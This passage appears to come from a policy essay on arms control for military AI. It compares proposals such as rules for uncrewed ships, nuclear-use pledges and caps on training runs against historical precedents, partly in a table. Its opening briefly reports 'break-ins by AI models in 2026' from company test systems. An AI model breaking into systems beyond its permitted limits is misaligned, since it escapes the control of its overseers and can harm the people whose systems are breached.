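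No AI scare has been comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 may have helped to produce the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, but they came from companies' test systems, not from either country's armed forces. The mistaken American report about a Chinese ship came closer to causing a military crisis, but the episode ended before any clash. Waiting for a worse scare would be dangerous because it might turn into a war. Baker suggests preparing for one by starting with an incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

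### How the proposals for military AI compare

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's conditions to the main proposals. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence about each proposal.

| Proposal | Costs armed forces little? | Clear line? | Few countries needed? | Visible compliance? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships | Yes | Yes, if it sets distances | Yes | Yes | Incidents at Sea |
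| Human decision on nuclear use | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No | Partly | No | Rarely | Landmine treaty |
| Human approval of every strike | No | Partly | No | No | Submarine rules |
| Cap on large armed uncrewed ships | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Washington Naval Treaty |
| Cap on the largest training runs | No | Yes, but it needs frequent revision | Yes, for now | Not yet | START |

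Judged by earlier agreements, rules for encounters at sea are the strongest proposal here, and the only one with a close precedent that has lasted more than fifty years. The nuclear pledge is weaker than it looks, because a violation could be hidden as well as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important factor in whether arms control succeeds, so a proposal that rates well on several other factors can still fail. Caps on large uncrewed ships and on training runs would both deny the armed forces something they want. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such limits on missiles when they were roughly equal and could count each other's weapons. The cap on ships mainly needs two governments that want it, but the cap on training runs also needs an inspection system that does not yet exist.
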